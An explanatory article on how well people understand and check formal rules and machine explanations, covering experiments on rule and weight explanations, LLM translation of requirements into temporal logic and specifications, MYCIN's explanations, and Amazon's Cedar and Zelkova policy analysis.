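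Each person first predicted how a neural network would classify 40 wines or mushrooms, and learned the network's answer after each one. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others. A person who guessed would score 50%, and one who followed the explanations perfectly would score about 90%, since the explanations matched the network in 90% of cases.

People who saw rules scored 79% on mushrooms and 75% on wines while the rules were visible, but only 64% on each when they had to remember them. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people who saw weights. The better format also depended on the topic. People scored higher on mushrooms with rules than with weights when the explanation was visible (79% to 66%), but higher on wines with weights than with rules when they worked from memory (72% to 64%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom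 data had more relationships that a weighted sum describes poorly, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

Interviews with 24 students in an earlier part of the study suggest why rules are harder to remember. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to recall which question comes first, the exact threshold and which question follows from each answer. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. People using weights could often manage by remembering which features counted for or against a class and roughly how much.

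In the second half of the experiment, people had to change one feature of a case so that the network would change its answer. On wines, people who had seen weights succeeded in 44% of trials and those who had seen rules in 27%. On mushrooms there was no significant difference. The scores were low partly because the rules only approximated the network, so a person could correctly cross a threshold in the tree without crossing the network's boundary. For example, if the tree's threshold for alcohol is 11% and the network changes its answer at 11.5%, raising a wine from 10.8% to 11.1% changes only the tree's answer. People who saw rules made smaller changes, which made this mistake more likely.

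Everyone in this experiment saw explanations in some trials and the network's answers in all the prediction trials, so the results cannot show whether people would have learned as much from the answers alone.

### Michie's criterion

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the three levels of machine learning that Donald Michie described in 1988. Weak machine learning gets better at a task with more data. Strong machine learning also produces a symbolic statement of what it has learned. With ultra-strong machine learning, people who study that statement do better on new cases than people who study only the data. Testing for this level requires comparing the two groups.

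Researchers have applied the criterion mainly to inductive logic programming. This kind of software takes examples of a concept, counterexamples and background facts, and searches for a logic program that entails all the examples and none of the counterexamples. Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning in 2018. Their participants classified new cases of a relational concept better after seeing a program that a computer had learned from the examples than after studying the examples alone. The researchers also measured how long people took to inspect a program and whether they could give the concept a fitting name.

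Lun Ai, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has since led several experiments that use the same comparison. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect as

E_ex = C_ex − C

C is people's average accuracy on new cases after they study only examples of a concept, and C_ex is their average accuracy after they study an explanation based on the program that a machine learned from those examples. The explanation's effect is C_ex − C, so if the first group scores 60% and the second 72%, the effect is +12 points. An explanation is beneficial if its effect is positive and harmful if its effect is negative.

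The criterion is demanding because an explanation has to help people more than spending the same time studying examples would. But it measures how well explanations teach, which doesn't establish that they help with oversight. A person can learn a good strategy from a program without being able to tell whether another program contains a mistake.

### A program that helped with two moves and harmed with three

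The program in that experiment describes how the first player, X, can win at tic-tac-toe. A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The version below has the same structure as the machine's program but more descriptive names.

```
win1(Board, Next) :- move(Board, Next), won(Next).

win2(Board, Next) :- move(Board, Next), fork(Next).
fork(Board) :- pairs(Board, x, 2), pairs(Board, o, 0).

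win3(Board, Next) :- move(Board, Next), good_threat(Next).
good_threat(Board) :- pairs(Board, x, 1), forced_reply(Board).
forced_reply(Board) :- move(Board, Next), after_block(Next).
after_block(Board) :- pairs(Board, x, 0), fork_possible(Board).
fork_possible(Board) :- win2(Board, Next), fork(Next).
```

The first line says that X can win at once if some move turns the current board into one on which X has won. The next two lines say that X can win in two moves by making a move that leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none. Take this board, with X to play:

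```
X  .  O
.  O  .
.  .  X
```

If X takes the bottom-left corner, X has a pair in the left column and another in the bottom row. The same move blocks O's only pair, which is on the diagonal. O can then block only one of X's pairs, so X completes the other. The remaining five lines describe a win in three moves. X makes a single pair, O has to block it, and X's next move creates two pairs.

Participants read short English explanations with pictures of the board. The researchers produced these from the Prolog program, partly by hand. They also had to disguise the game, because trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe had produced no consistent effect. Most of the adults already played reasonably well, and the information overwhelmed the middle-school students. In the disguised version, a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The possible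 moves and wins correspond exactly to those of tic-tac-toe.

Ninety people recruited online chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others and then chose moves in 15 rotated or mirrored versions of the first set. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but only one group also saw the explanations. The researchers analyzed the 58 people whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group:

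| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | no significant difference |
| Win in two moves | better than learning from examples alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Only the result showing harm meets the threshold of about p < 0.017 that a common correction for three comparisons would require. A repetition with students in Germany had only nine people in the analysis, too few to add useful evidence.

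Few participants could put the strategy into words afterward. Among online participants who had seen the explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of a two-move win were clear and complete, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. Nobody gave a clear and complete description of a three-move win. Some people therefore learned to choose the right move but could not state the rule behind it, which would be a problem for anyone who has to justify a decision.

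### Why complexity might turn help into harm

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation does not help if following it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. This fits the one-move wins, where the program's only instruction is to look for a winning move. For two-move wins, counting pairs is a shortcut because the player does not have to imagine each of O's replies.

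An explanation is harmful, on this account, if the program is too complex for people to learn. Its complexity depends on how many programs of the same size a learner would have to choose between. If m is the number of templates for clauses, p the number of basic predicates, j the largest number of conditions in a clause and n the number of clauses, the number of possible programs is at most

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

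In this experiment m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 possible programs with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. From people's written descriptions, the researchers estimated that the online participants could learn about two clauses and the students about four. The program for three-move wins has seven clauses after a computer has simplified it.

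Partial learning plausibly explains the harm. A player who remembers only "make one pair" will often make a threat that O blocks, and then have no further threat to make. Someone who had never seen the explanation might have looked further ahead.

The evidence for the formula is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The researchers estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same participants whose results they then explained. Three-move wins also require players to look further ahead, so the two tasks differed in more than program length. A stronger test would give different people short and long explanations of the same move.

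### Teaching the parts first

People might learn a long program in pieces if it is hard to learn all at once. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with people who had no programming background. Participants learned to sort objects by weight, comparing two at a time on a balance. The machine had learned a version of merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted sequences into longer ones.

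The task has two parts: merging two sequences that are already sorted, and sorting a whole collection. If the learning software already has a program for merging, its program for sorting needs only three rules, shown here with plainer names:

```
sort(Old, New) :- merge(Old, Mid), sort(Mid, New).
sort(Old, New) :- return_to_pile(Old, Mid), sort(Mid, New).
sort(Old, New) :- one_left(Old, Mid), one_left(Mid, New).
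```

The first rule merges two sequences and continues sorting, the second returns the merged sequences to the pile, and the third stops when only one sequence is left. Without a program for merging, the software needs five rules, because the rules must include the steps of a merge.

People who learned merging first understood sorting better than those who learned sorting first. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller parts and combining the results. When people also saw explanations based on the program, they adapted their sorting strategies and performed better.

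The named concept "merge" helped the novices here, while named concepts had slowed readers of the rules about aliens. This may be because the novices had practiced merging before they met it inside a larger procedure, while the readers had to look up "windy" in the middle of a question. If so, an organization could train its staff in the vocabulary and then give them shorter rules, but this would not help members of the public who see the rules only once.

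### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier experiments, researchers wrote the explanations by hand or prepared templates for them. The 2025 experiment by Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could write them instead. Two models translated logic programs into plain English, another combined their translations, and three models scored the results. They gave the new explanations higher scores than templates from which people had successfully learned in earlier studies.

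The explanations taught people how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored people's choices of test by this measure, then gave them similar problems about blocked water pipes and about finding a number in an ordered list.

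Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also saw the language models' explanations and 42 saw short ones written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. The language models' explanations therefore failed Michie's criterion, and so did the experts' explanations for the group as a whole.

The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. On the circuits, those who saw the experts' explanations clearly outperformed those who learned alone and those who saw the language models' explanations. The researchers made this comparison only after the planned analysis had found nothing, and they tried several other ways of dividing the participants, so the result needs to be replicated. They suggest that the experts' explanations worked better because they were brief and stated the main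 rule, while the language models' were well organized but wordy.

The language models' scores did not predict what people would learn, and they were not a reliable guide to correctness either. For one of the three lessons, the human experts had to reject other high-scoring explanations for ignoring the circuit's structure. Newer models may write better explanations, but developers still need to test them on people, because a high score from another model is not evidence that people have learned from an explanation.

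### Which readers, tasks and sizes

The evidence for rules is strongest for applying a small, visible rule set to one case. People who passed the practice questions could do this with up to ten lines, although longer sets took more time. An official with the three-line list for predicting reoffending on her desk could probably work out what it predicts for a defendant. She would be more likely to make a mistake if the defendant asked what would have changed the prediction.

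A defendant who hears the list read out once in court has a harder task. People who had to recall a tree of two or three questions correctly predicted the network's answer only 64% of the time, even after studying the tree repeatedly. The defendant should get the list in writing, with unfamiliar terms explained where they appear.

The useful size was even smaller for teaching. A strategy with two conditions on the board improved people's play, while one with seven clauses made it worse. Explanations also offer little benefit to people who can already do the task, and they may overwhelm beginners. Nobody has yet found a length that suits all readers.

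## Tests of language models that translate between ordinary and formal language

Few people in the earlier experiments could write temporal logic reliably, but language models can now translate a requirement from ordinary language into a formal specification, which is called autoformalization. The person still has to confirm that the specification matches what they meant before relying on a checker's result, and this may require reading a formula they could not have written.

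Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software is now confirming that a specification matches what the user meant. For example, if a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, the program could turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 by keeping one of the 2s, or into 1, 3, 4 by dropping both. A language model picks one reading and writes code that looks right. AI tools produce code faster than people can review it, and a checker can't catch the wrong reading without a specification to check against. A language model can write the specification too, but only the user can confirm that it is right.

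Hickey (2026) proposes in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* that engineers stop reading code and review only specifications. A misread specification would then do far more damage than it does today.

### One instruction, two formulas

A benchmark of instructions for robots contains the sentence "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 stand for places. Let them be the kitchen and the charging dock. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, point out that the sentence has two readings. On the loose one, the robot has to visit the kitchen at some point and end up at the dock afterward:

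F(kitchen ∧ F G dock)

On the strict one, "first" also forbids the robot to be at the dock before it has been to the kitchen:

(¬dock U kitchen) ∧ F(kitchen ∧ F G dock)

The following trace satisfies the loose formula and violates the strict one, because the robot is at the dock in state 0:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | dock | hall | kitchen | hall | dock | dock |

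The benchmark's official answer follows the loose reading. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict one, since a writer who adds "first" presumably means something by it. But a robot that starts the day on its charging dock could never satisfy the strict formula. An owner would probably notice this at once in the trace but might well miss it in the formula.

Both formulas also fail to capture "stay there". On a finite trace, F G dock is true whenever the robot is at the dock in the last state, so neither formula requires the robot to stay for more than one step.

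Even a short sentence can be ambiguous. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) finds three readings of "every request is followed by a grant", in which the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at any later time.

### How accurately models translate into LTL

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six language models 15 requirements from published software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers graded the 450 formulas by hand.

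| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The test has so few requirements that translating one more or one fewer correctly changes a score by almost seven points, so the ranking is rough. Stronger models have also appeared since. The scores for five attempts matter less to most users, because someone who can read LTL has to pick the right formula.

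Only two of the wrong formulas had faulty syntax, which a computer would have caught. The most common error, with 32 cases, was to leave out part of the requirement, and 23 formulas could be true even when the system violated the requirement. The models did worst on a rule that allows a manual override except under two named conditions, e and h. A typical answer, from GPT 5-mini, was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

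Here a means that a certain control mode is active, and p means that the system permits the override. Under the formula, the system must permit the override when neither condition holds. The formula doesn't restrict what happens when one of them holds, so a system that always permits the override satisfies it. Only 17% of the answers to this requirement were right. People had made a similar mistake with "if ... then" in the experiments on Z.

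### Faults in the benchmarks

Saha and colleagues audited four commonly used benchmarks for translators, each a collection of English sentences paired with LTL formulas, and removed 48% of the items. In one collection, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data, so a translator could have memorized the answers. Another 60 items, from two other collections, were ambiguous about timing, like the instruction about the kitchen. The other 18 removed items had a formula that was wrong, was always true or always false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. The researchers also reworded seven items in which a word such as "there" could refer to either of two places.

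They then compared ordinary prompting of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 with their own method, NeuroSTAR, which uses the same two models. NeuroSTAR collects several candidate formulas and computes traces on which the formulas disagree. A language model judges which of these traces fit the English, and the models revise their formulas accordingly.

| Collection | Ordinary prompting | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
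| Robot instructions, with ambiguous items | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Robot instructions, without them | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Synthetic sentences, with ambiguous items | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Synthetic sentences, without them | 97.4% | 100% |

Removing the ambiguous items raised the scores more than the new method did. With those items included, AdaRule, a program that learns translation rules from training items, had the best score on the synthetic sentences (78.9%). The annotators had consistently chosen the loose reading, and AdaRule could learn to do the same from their answers, even though nothing in the English implies that reading.

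Andresel and colleagues found the same problem in another benchmark, a set of 36 hard sentences. Their translator, which runs on the small open model Qwen2.5-14B, produced the expert's formula for 50.0% of the sentences, or 63.9% when they also accepted formulas for other plausible readings. One of the sentences was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The expert's formula meant "whenever a and b are not both true", while the model's meant "whenever both are false". When the researchers added a near-copy of the sentence, with the expert's formula attached, to the examples given to the model, it produced a formula that matched the expert's reading. This raised its score, but a user who meant that both are false would now get the wrong formula.

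A high benchmark score shows that a translator can use the logic correctly and interprets common phrases as the annotators did. When a sentence is ambiguous, the score doesn't measure whether the translation matches what a particular user meant.

### Translating a driving code

The benchmark's robot instructions average nine words, far fewer than most real rules. Saha and colleagues also translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words each. Four initial attempts, two by each model, all had the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the legal sections.

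No official formulas exist for these laws, so the researchers took one of the shortest traces that violated each formula and judged whether it also broke the law. The trace did for 89 of the 106 formulas they reviewed (84%). This check can detect formulas that forbid something the law allows, but not formulas that allow something the law forbids.

The researchers' own showcase has such a gap. The law requires drivers to pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches, and to stay there until it has passed. Leaving out an exception for police directions, the formula is

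G(siren → F(stopped ∧ ((stopped U ¬siren) ∨ G stopped)))

where "siren" means that an emergency vehicle is approaching and "stopped" means that the driver has stopped at the side of the road. The F stands for the law's "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", but it sets no deadline. A driver who ignores an ambulance and pulls over at the end of the trip, long after it has gone, satisfies the formula.

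Another law describes several kinds of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR translated it as "always not aggressive driving", using a single proposition for all of them. The formula is correct, but it doesn't specify which behaviors are aggressive, so whoever labels the traces has to decide.

### Checks that compare a specification with code

A specification can wrongly reject correct results or accept incorrect ones. Specialists disagree on the terminology. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts every correct result. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call that property "complete" and use "sound" for a specification that accepts no incorrect result.

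When the code already exists, a verifier can prove that it satisfies a generated specification, but this is a weak check of the specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java programs, nearly all written by language models, that had passed a verifier. Of these, 22.7% did not specify what the program should return, so any result would have satisfied them. Only 35.6% accepted most correct results and rejected most incorrect ones.

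*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes a program's behavior and checks whether the program still satisfies its specification. If it does, a language model has to write a stricter one. A verifier proved 1,022 of 1,421 properties of open-source programs with the resulting specifications, and 883 with those from the coding agent Codex. But a specification that a model derives from code describes what the code does, so it can turn a bug into a requirement.

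### Generated examples

Language models can also work directly from the English and write examples that a specification should accept or reject. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tested this with GPT-5 and the modeling language Alloy. GPT-5 wrote small example situations for 43 requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses". The researchers then ran the examples against thousands of wrong specifications that students had written for the same requirements:

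| Examples per requirement | Wrong specifications missed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 to accept, 1 to reject | 38% |
| 2 to accept, 2 to reject | 17% |
| 3 to accept, 3 to reject | 10% |
| 5 to accept, 5 to reject | 6% |

These figures exclude requirements for which GPT-5 got any example wrong, 8 of the 43 in the last row. GPT-5 misread the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". In the exercise, "colleagues" meant professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5 took it to mean any other professor, as many students had. If examples are based on a misreading, a specification with the same misreading will pass them.

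Good examples also have to cover what a specification should leave open. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds a value in a list and may return any position where the value occurs. A model's specification required the first position, and the code passed the verifier because it happened to return the first one. The researchers caught the mistake when a test that should have failed succeeded.

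### Writing the specification twice

Models often repeat the same mistake, which makes it harder to detect by comparing several of a model's answers than a random mistake would be. In one task from Dai and colleagues, a program has to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications that Qwen3.6-Flash wrote for this program, eight wrongly allowed −1 even when such a position exists and only five were right, so a vote would pick the wrong version.

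Dai and colleagues have the model write each specification in two artificial languages. Software builds both languages from pieces of the model's earlier attempts, so that each attempt has a different structure in each language. This keeps the model from copying the form of one answer into the other. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent.

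They compared this with voting and translation back from English. In the latter, a model describes a specification in English, translates that description into a new specification, and keeps the original if the two are equivalent. The first two columns of figures are for Qwen3.6-Flash in reasoning mode, and the last two combine all three model settings they tested. "Easier" and "harder" refer to two sets of programming tasks.

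| Method | Accepted ones that are correct, easier | Same, harder | Tasks with an accepted specification, easier | Same, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 42% | 28% | | |
| Voting | 63% | 58% | 73% | 49% |
| Into English and back | 71% | 41% | 65% | 52% |
| Two languages | 69% | 64% | 30% | 9% |

The method with two languages is the most cautious and gives no answer for most tasks, yet about a third of the specifications it accepts are wrong. Its caution is partly justified, because the models' initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones.

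Two wrong specifications were less likely to share a mistake if they were written in different languages. When both were in the same language, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time on the easier tasks and 10% on the harder ones. When they were in different languages, the figures were 22% and 6%.

Disagreement between the languages can be useful. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. For an empty word, the answer is yes under all ten specifications in one language but no under eight of the ten in the other. The task description does not mention empty words, so the user needs to decide which answer is correct.

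### English descriptions, conflict checks and timelines

Translating a formula into English and back tests whether a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. If a model chooses the loose formula for the kitchen instruction and describes it accurately, translating the description back will give the same formula, even if the owner meant the strict one. The owner could read the English description, but in the capture-the-flag experiment an English version of the specification did not help people judge it.

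Software can also check whether requirements contradict each other. Andresel and colleagues gave their translator three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The solver correctly reported a conflict, but for the wrong reason. The model had translated the second requirement as "no request is ever made", which contradicts the third. An engineer who saw only the warning would have blamed the requirements without noticing the faulty translation. A mistranslation that causes no conflict would produce no warning.

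Newcomb and Ochoa recommend using the tool ltl2timeline to show non-specialists a formula as a timeline, but they did not test whether this helps people find errors. Their example is a formula that GPT 5.2 wrote, (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. It has no "always" operator, so it constrains only the start of a trace. A timeline could show this, but the reader would still have to know whether the requirement was meant to apply throughout the trace.

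### Whether people find the faults

The most encouraging study with people used examples instead of formulas. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped build, has a language model write several candidate programs and finds inputs on which they give different results. The user then says whether a proposed result for such an input is correct. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", the question might be whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers "no" rules out every program that keeps duplicates. Lahiri reports that 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

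This fits the finding that people apply an LTL formula to a single trace more reliably than they write a formula. But the sample was small, and the tasks came from programming benchmarks, so the developers were not describing programs they wanted themselves. TiCoder also looks for questions where the candidate programs disagree, so a misreading they all share is unlikely to come up.

Faria and colleagues tested an assistant for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The assistant writes specifications and the extra statements the verifier needs for a proof. Seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny each attempted three tasks with the assistant and three without it. They succeeded on 86% of the tasks with it and 42% without it, and took an average of 6.2 minutes with it and 11.1 without it. The 42% matches 8 successes in 19 tasks, although the design called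 for 21 tasks without the assistant. The students gave the assistant a good usability score, 74.6 out of 100.

The researchers had supplied test cases that only a correct specification would pass, so the students did not have to find faults by reading. The study shows that the assistant saves work once somebody has written tests for the right behavior. The usability score shows that the students liked the assistant, but it is no evidence that they would have noticed a wrong specification.

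Even experts can approve a specification with a serious gap. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong", but it didn't require the result to include every common element, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Everything in the specification was true of a correct program, so the reviewers could find the gap only by noticing the missing requirement. Software found it by changing correct results into wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

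To measure whether people can do this, researchers would have to give people specifications with known faults and count how many faults they find, as the experiment on Python assertions did. Hickey has designed an experiment to test whether a different kind of logic makes specifications easier to read, and fixed its protocol before recruiting any readers. He estimates that reviewing only specifications would reduce the attention review requires by more than 90%, and plans to measure this by counting lines. Line counts are a poor guide to how hard a specification is to check, since the specification that misled the expert reviewers was two lines long.

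## Case reports from medicine, access control and law

Participants in an experiment lose little when they misread a formal rule, but in medicine, computer security and public benefits, engineers have built systems whose rules decided real cases or nearly did. Reports on these systems give some evidence of who read the rules, which errors were found and who was held responsible for them.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

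MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It reasoned with if-then rules that the researchers had obtained from medical experts. One of them, Rule 37, helps to identify a bacterium. Its main conclusion, in simpler words, is

```
IF    the organism is gram-negative (a laboratory stain result), and
      it is rod-shaped, and
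      it can live with or without oxygen, and
      the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital
THEN  there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8)
      that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae
```

MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules with conclusions about the organism's identity, then for rules that could establish those rules' conditions, and it prompted the doctor for any facts it still needed. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program recorded every goal and rule it tried in a tree.

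MYCIN's explanations came from that tree. When the program displayed a question about whether a patient had acquired the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then moved one step up the tree to Rule 37 and displayed the conditions it had already established and the one it was checking. A second WHY moved up another step, to a rule that determines the organism's exact identity from its family. Typing HOW moved down the tree to show where a finding came from. For the finding that the organism could live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 27. For the stain result, it showed that the doctor had supplied it.

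These explanations were faithful, unlike LIME's approximations, because MYCIN displayed the rules it had used. The English also took little work to produce. The researchers built all the rules from about 60 components and wrote an English template for each, so a new rule needed no separate translation.

### The blind evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. For each one, the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription without knowing who had written which, or that one came from a computer program.

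| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases in which a treatable cause went untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the ten prescribers differed, which the student's low score may largely explain, but not that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

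The raters judged prescriptions without seeing the rules, so the evaluation is good evidence that the rules produced sound advice for such cases, but it did not test whether a doctor could have caught a bad rule by reading it. Yu and colleagues left open whether practicing physicians would accept the program and what its legal implications were. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so these questions never had to be settled.

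### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. The attempt revealed how much the rules left out (Clancey, 1983, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN did not contain the reason for the rule, which is that this antibiotic builds up in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. Without that reason, a doctor can't tell whether the danger is cosmetic or fatal, and so can't judge whether to prescribe the drug when no other will save the child.

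Another gap concerned the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the researchers had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, a student would have been wrong to take that sequence as a diagnostic strategy.

The order of conditions within a rule could matter a great deal. Some rules check that the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. The rule writers included the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, so MYCIN need not ask about them. This assumption is not written in the rules, and a reader could easily mistake age for a medical risk factor.

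Clancey explains that a number such as 0.8 in a rule about causes generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgment about how important it was to consider the disease when choosing a treatment. A rare but deadly infection could therefore get a higher number than its frequency justified, though a reader would probably take the number for a probability.

Clancey doesn't simply blame the people who wrote the rules, because the physicians he and his colleagues asked often could not justify rules that they believed and followed. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon leads to the chemistry of molecular bonds. He proposes that an explanation satisfies people when it connects the rule to a pattern they already know. To demonstrate this, he wrote a program that restated the reasons behind MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial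 meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule, for example, was that an alcoholic may inhale secretions that carry bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

Clancey does not think the rules should have described these causes in the first place, because doctors usually cannot observe how bacteria traveled through the body and only infer it once they have a diagnosis. A system that has to both reach decisions and explain them needs short rules for the first task and causal accounts for the second.

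Clancey later recalled labeling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think that it should have said "our representations" of what three named doctors knew. The difference matters for accountability because WHY and HOW could show which rule had produced a piece of advice, but someone had to go back to the doctors to find out whether it was the right rule.

### One Cedar policy and a question about it

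Access control decides who may open a file or use a service, and formal rules make such decisions constantly. Cedar, the policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that forbade interns to create to-do lists in an earlier example, can also grant access. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give this policy for the same application:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"GetList",
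  resource
)
when {
  principal in resource.readers ||
  principal in resource.editors
};
```

The sign || means "or", so the policy says that people may read a list if they belong to its readers or its editors. Suppose that a second policy lets owners do anything with their own lists, and that a manager wants to know whether anyone outside the two groups can read a list. Software can turn this into a search for a person p and a list r for which

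(p ∈ readers(r) ∨ p ∈ editors(r) ∨ p = owner(r)) ∧ p ∉ readers(r) ∧ p ∉ editors(r)

The part in parentheses describes what the policies allow, and the rest describes a person outside both groups. The solver finds an example, an owner who belongs to neither group. The manager probably wants owners to have access and can add them to the question as an exception. The solver then finds no example, which proves that nobody else can read any list, whatever users and lists the application has in future.

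The proof does not establish who the readers are. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a user named Andrew shares a list with the interns' team, and Aaron, an intern, can then read it although no policy has changed. Checking whether Aaron has access requires the membership data as well as the policy. The household robot's rule depended on its sensors in the same way.

Solvers can also compare an old set of policies with a new one. Cutler and colleagues give an invented example of a rewrite that was supposed to leave everyone's permissions unchanged. The solver found that interns could no longer see which lists they owned. The error is plausible because the new policy extended a restriction on one action to a second. In the team's tests on three sample applications, such comparisons typically took 45 to 134 milliseconds.

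Cedar also returns a list of the policies that determined each decision, which is the kind of record that accountability requires. But when Cedar refuses a request because no policy permits it, the list is empty, and the person refused has no rule to contest.

### How Amazon tested Cedar

A solver's proof is of little use if the software that enforces the policies behaves differently from the formal model. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore wrote a 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and compared it with the 15,693-line program that AWS runs. Every day, the team tests both versions on millions of randomly generated policies and requests to check that they give the same answers.

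The team found four bugs while trying to prove properties of Cedar's policy checker, and another 21 through random testing. Six of the 21 were in code that should read a policy back exactly as it was written. Another was in a third-party software package that misread internet addresses. These are good results for the method, but they all concern the software and don't show how often customers write policies that mean something other than what they intended.

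Evidence that people can read Cedar is much weaker. Cutler and colleagues rate its policies as equally or more readable than those of two competing languages, OpenFGA and Rego, but they call this judgment subjective and report no test with readers. All of them did the work while at AWS. They did measure speed, and found Cedar about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. OpenFGA's developers had told them that the version they used was intended mainly for debugging and had not been optimized.

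### Zelkova and a policy that looked safe

Zelkova, an older Amazon tool, analyzes policies in the language that AWS customers use to protect their data. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain it with two policies for a university course:

| Policy | Who may read what |
|---|---|
| X | Students may read the exam. Teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers. |
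| Y | Everyone may read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. |

Policy Y lets strangers read the answers, because "everyone" includes people who have nothing to do with the university. A hurried reader might miss this and approve Y because it contains the most important rule, keeping the answers from students. Many of the capture-the-flag players made a similar mistake. Zelkova can prove that Y allows everything X allows and find requests that only Y allows, such as a stranger reading the answers.

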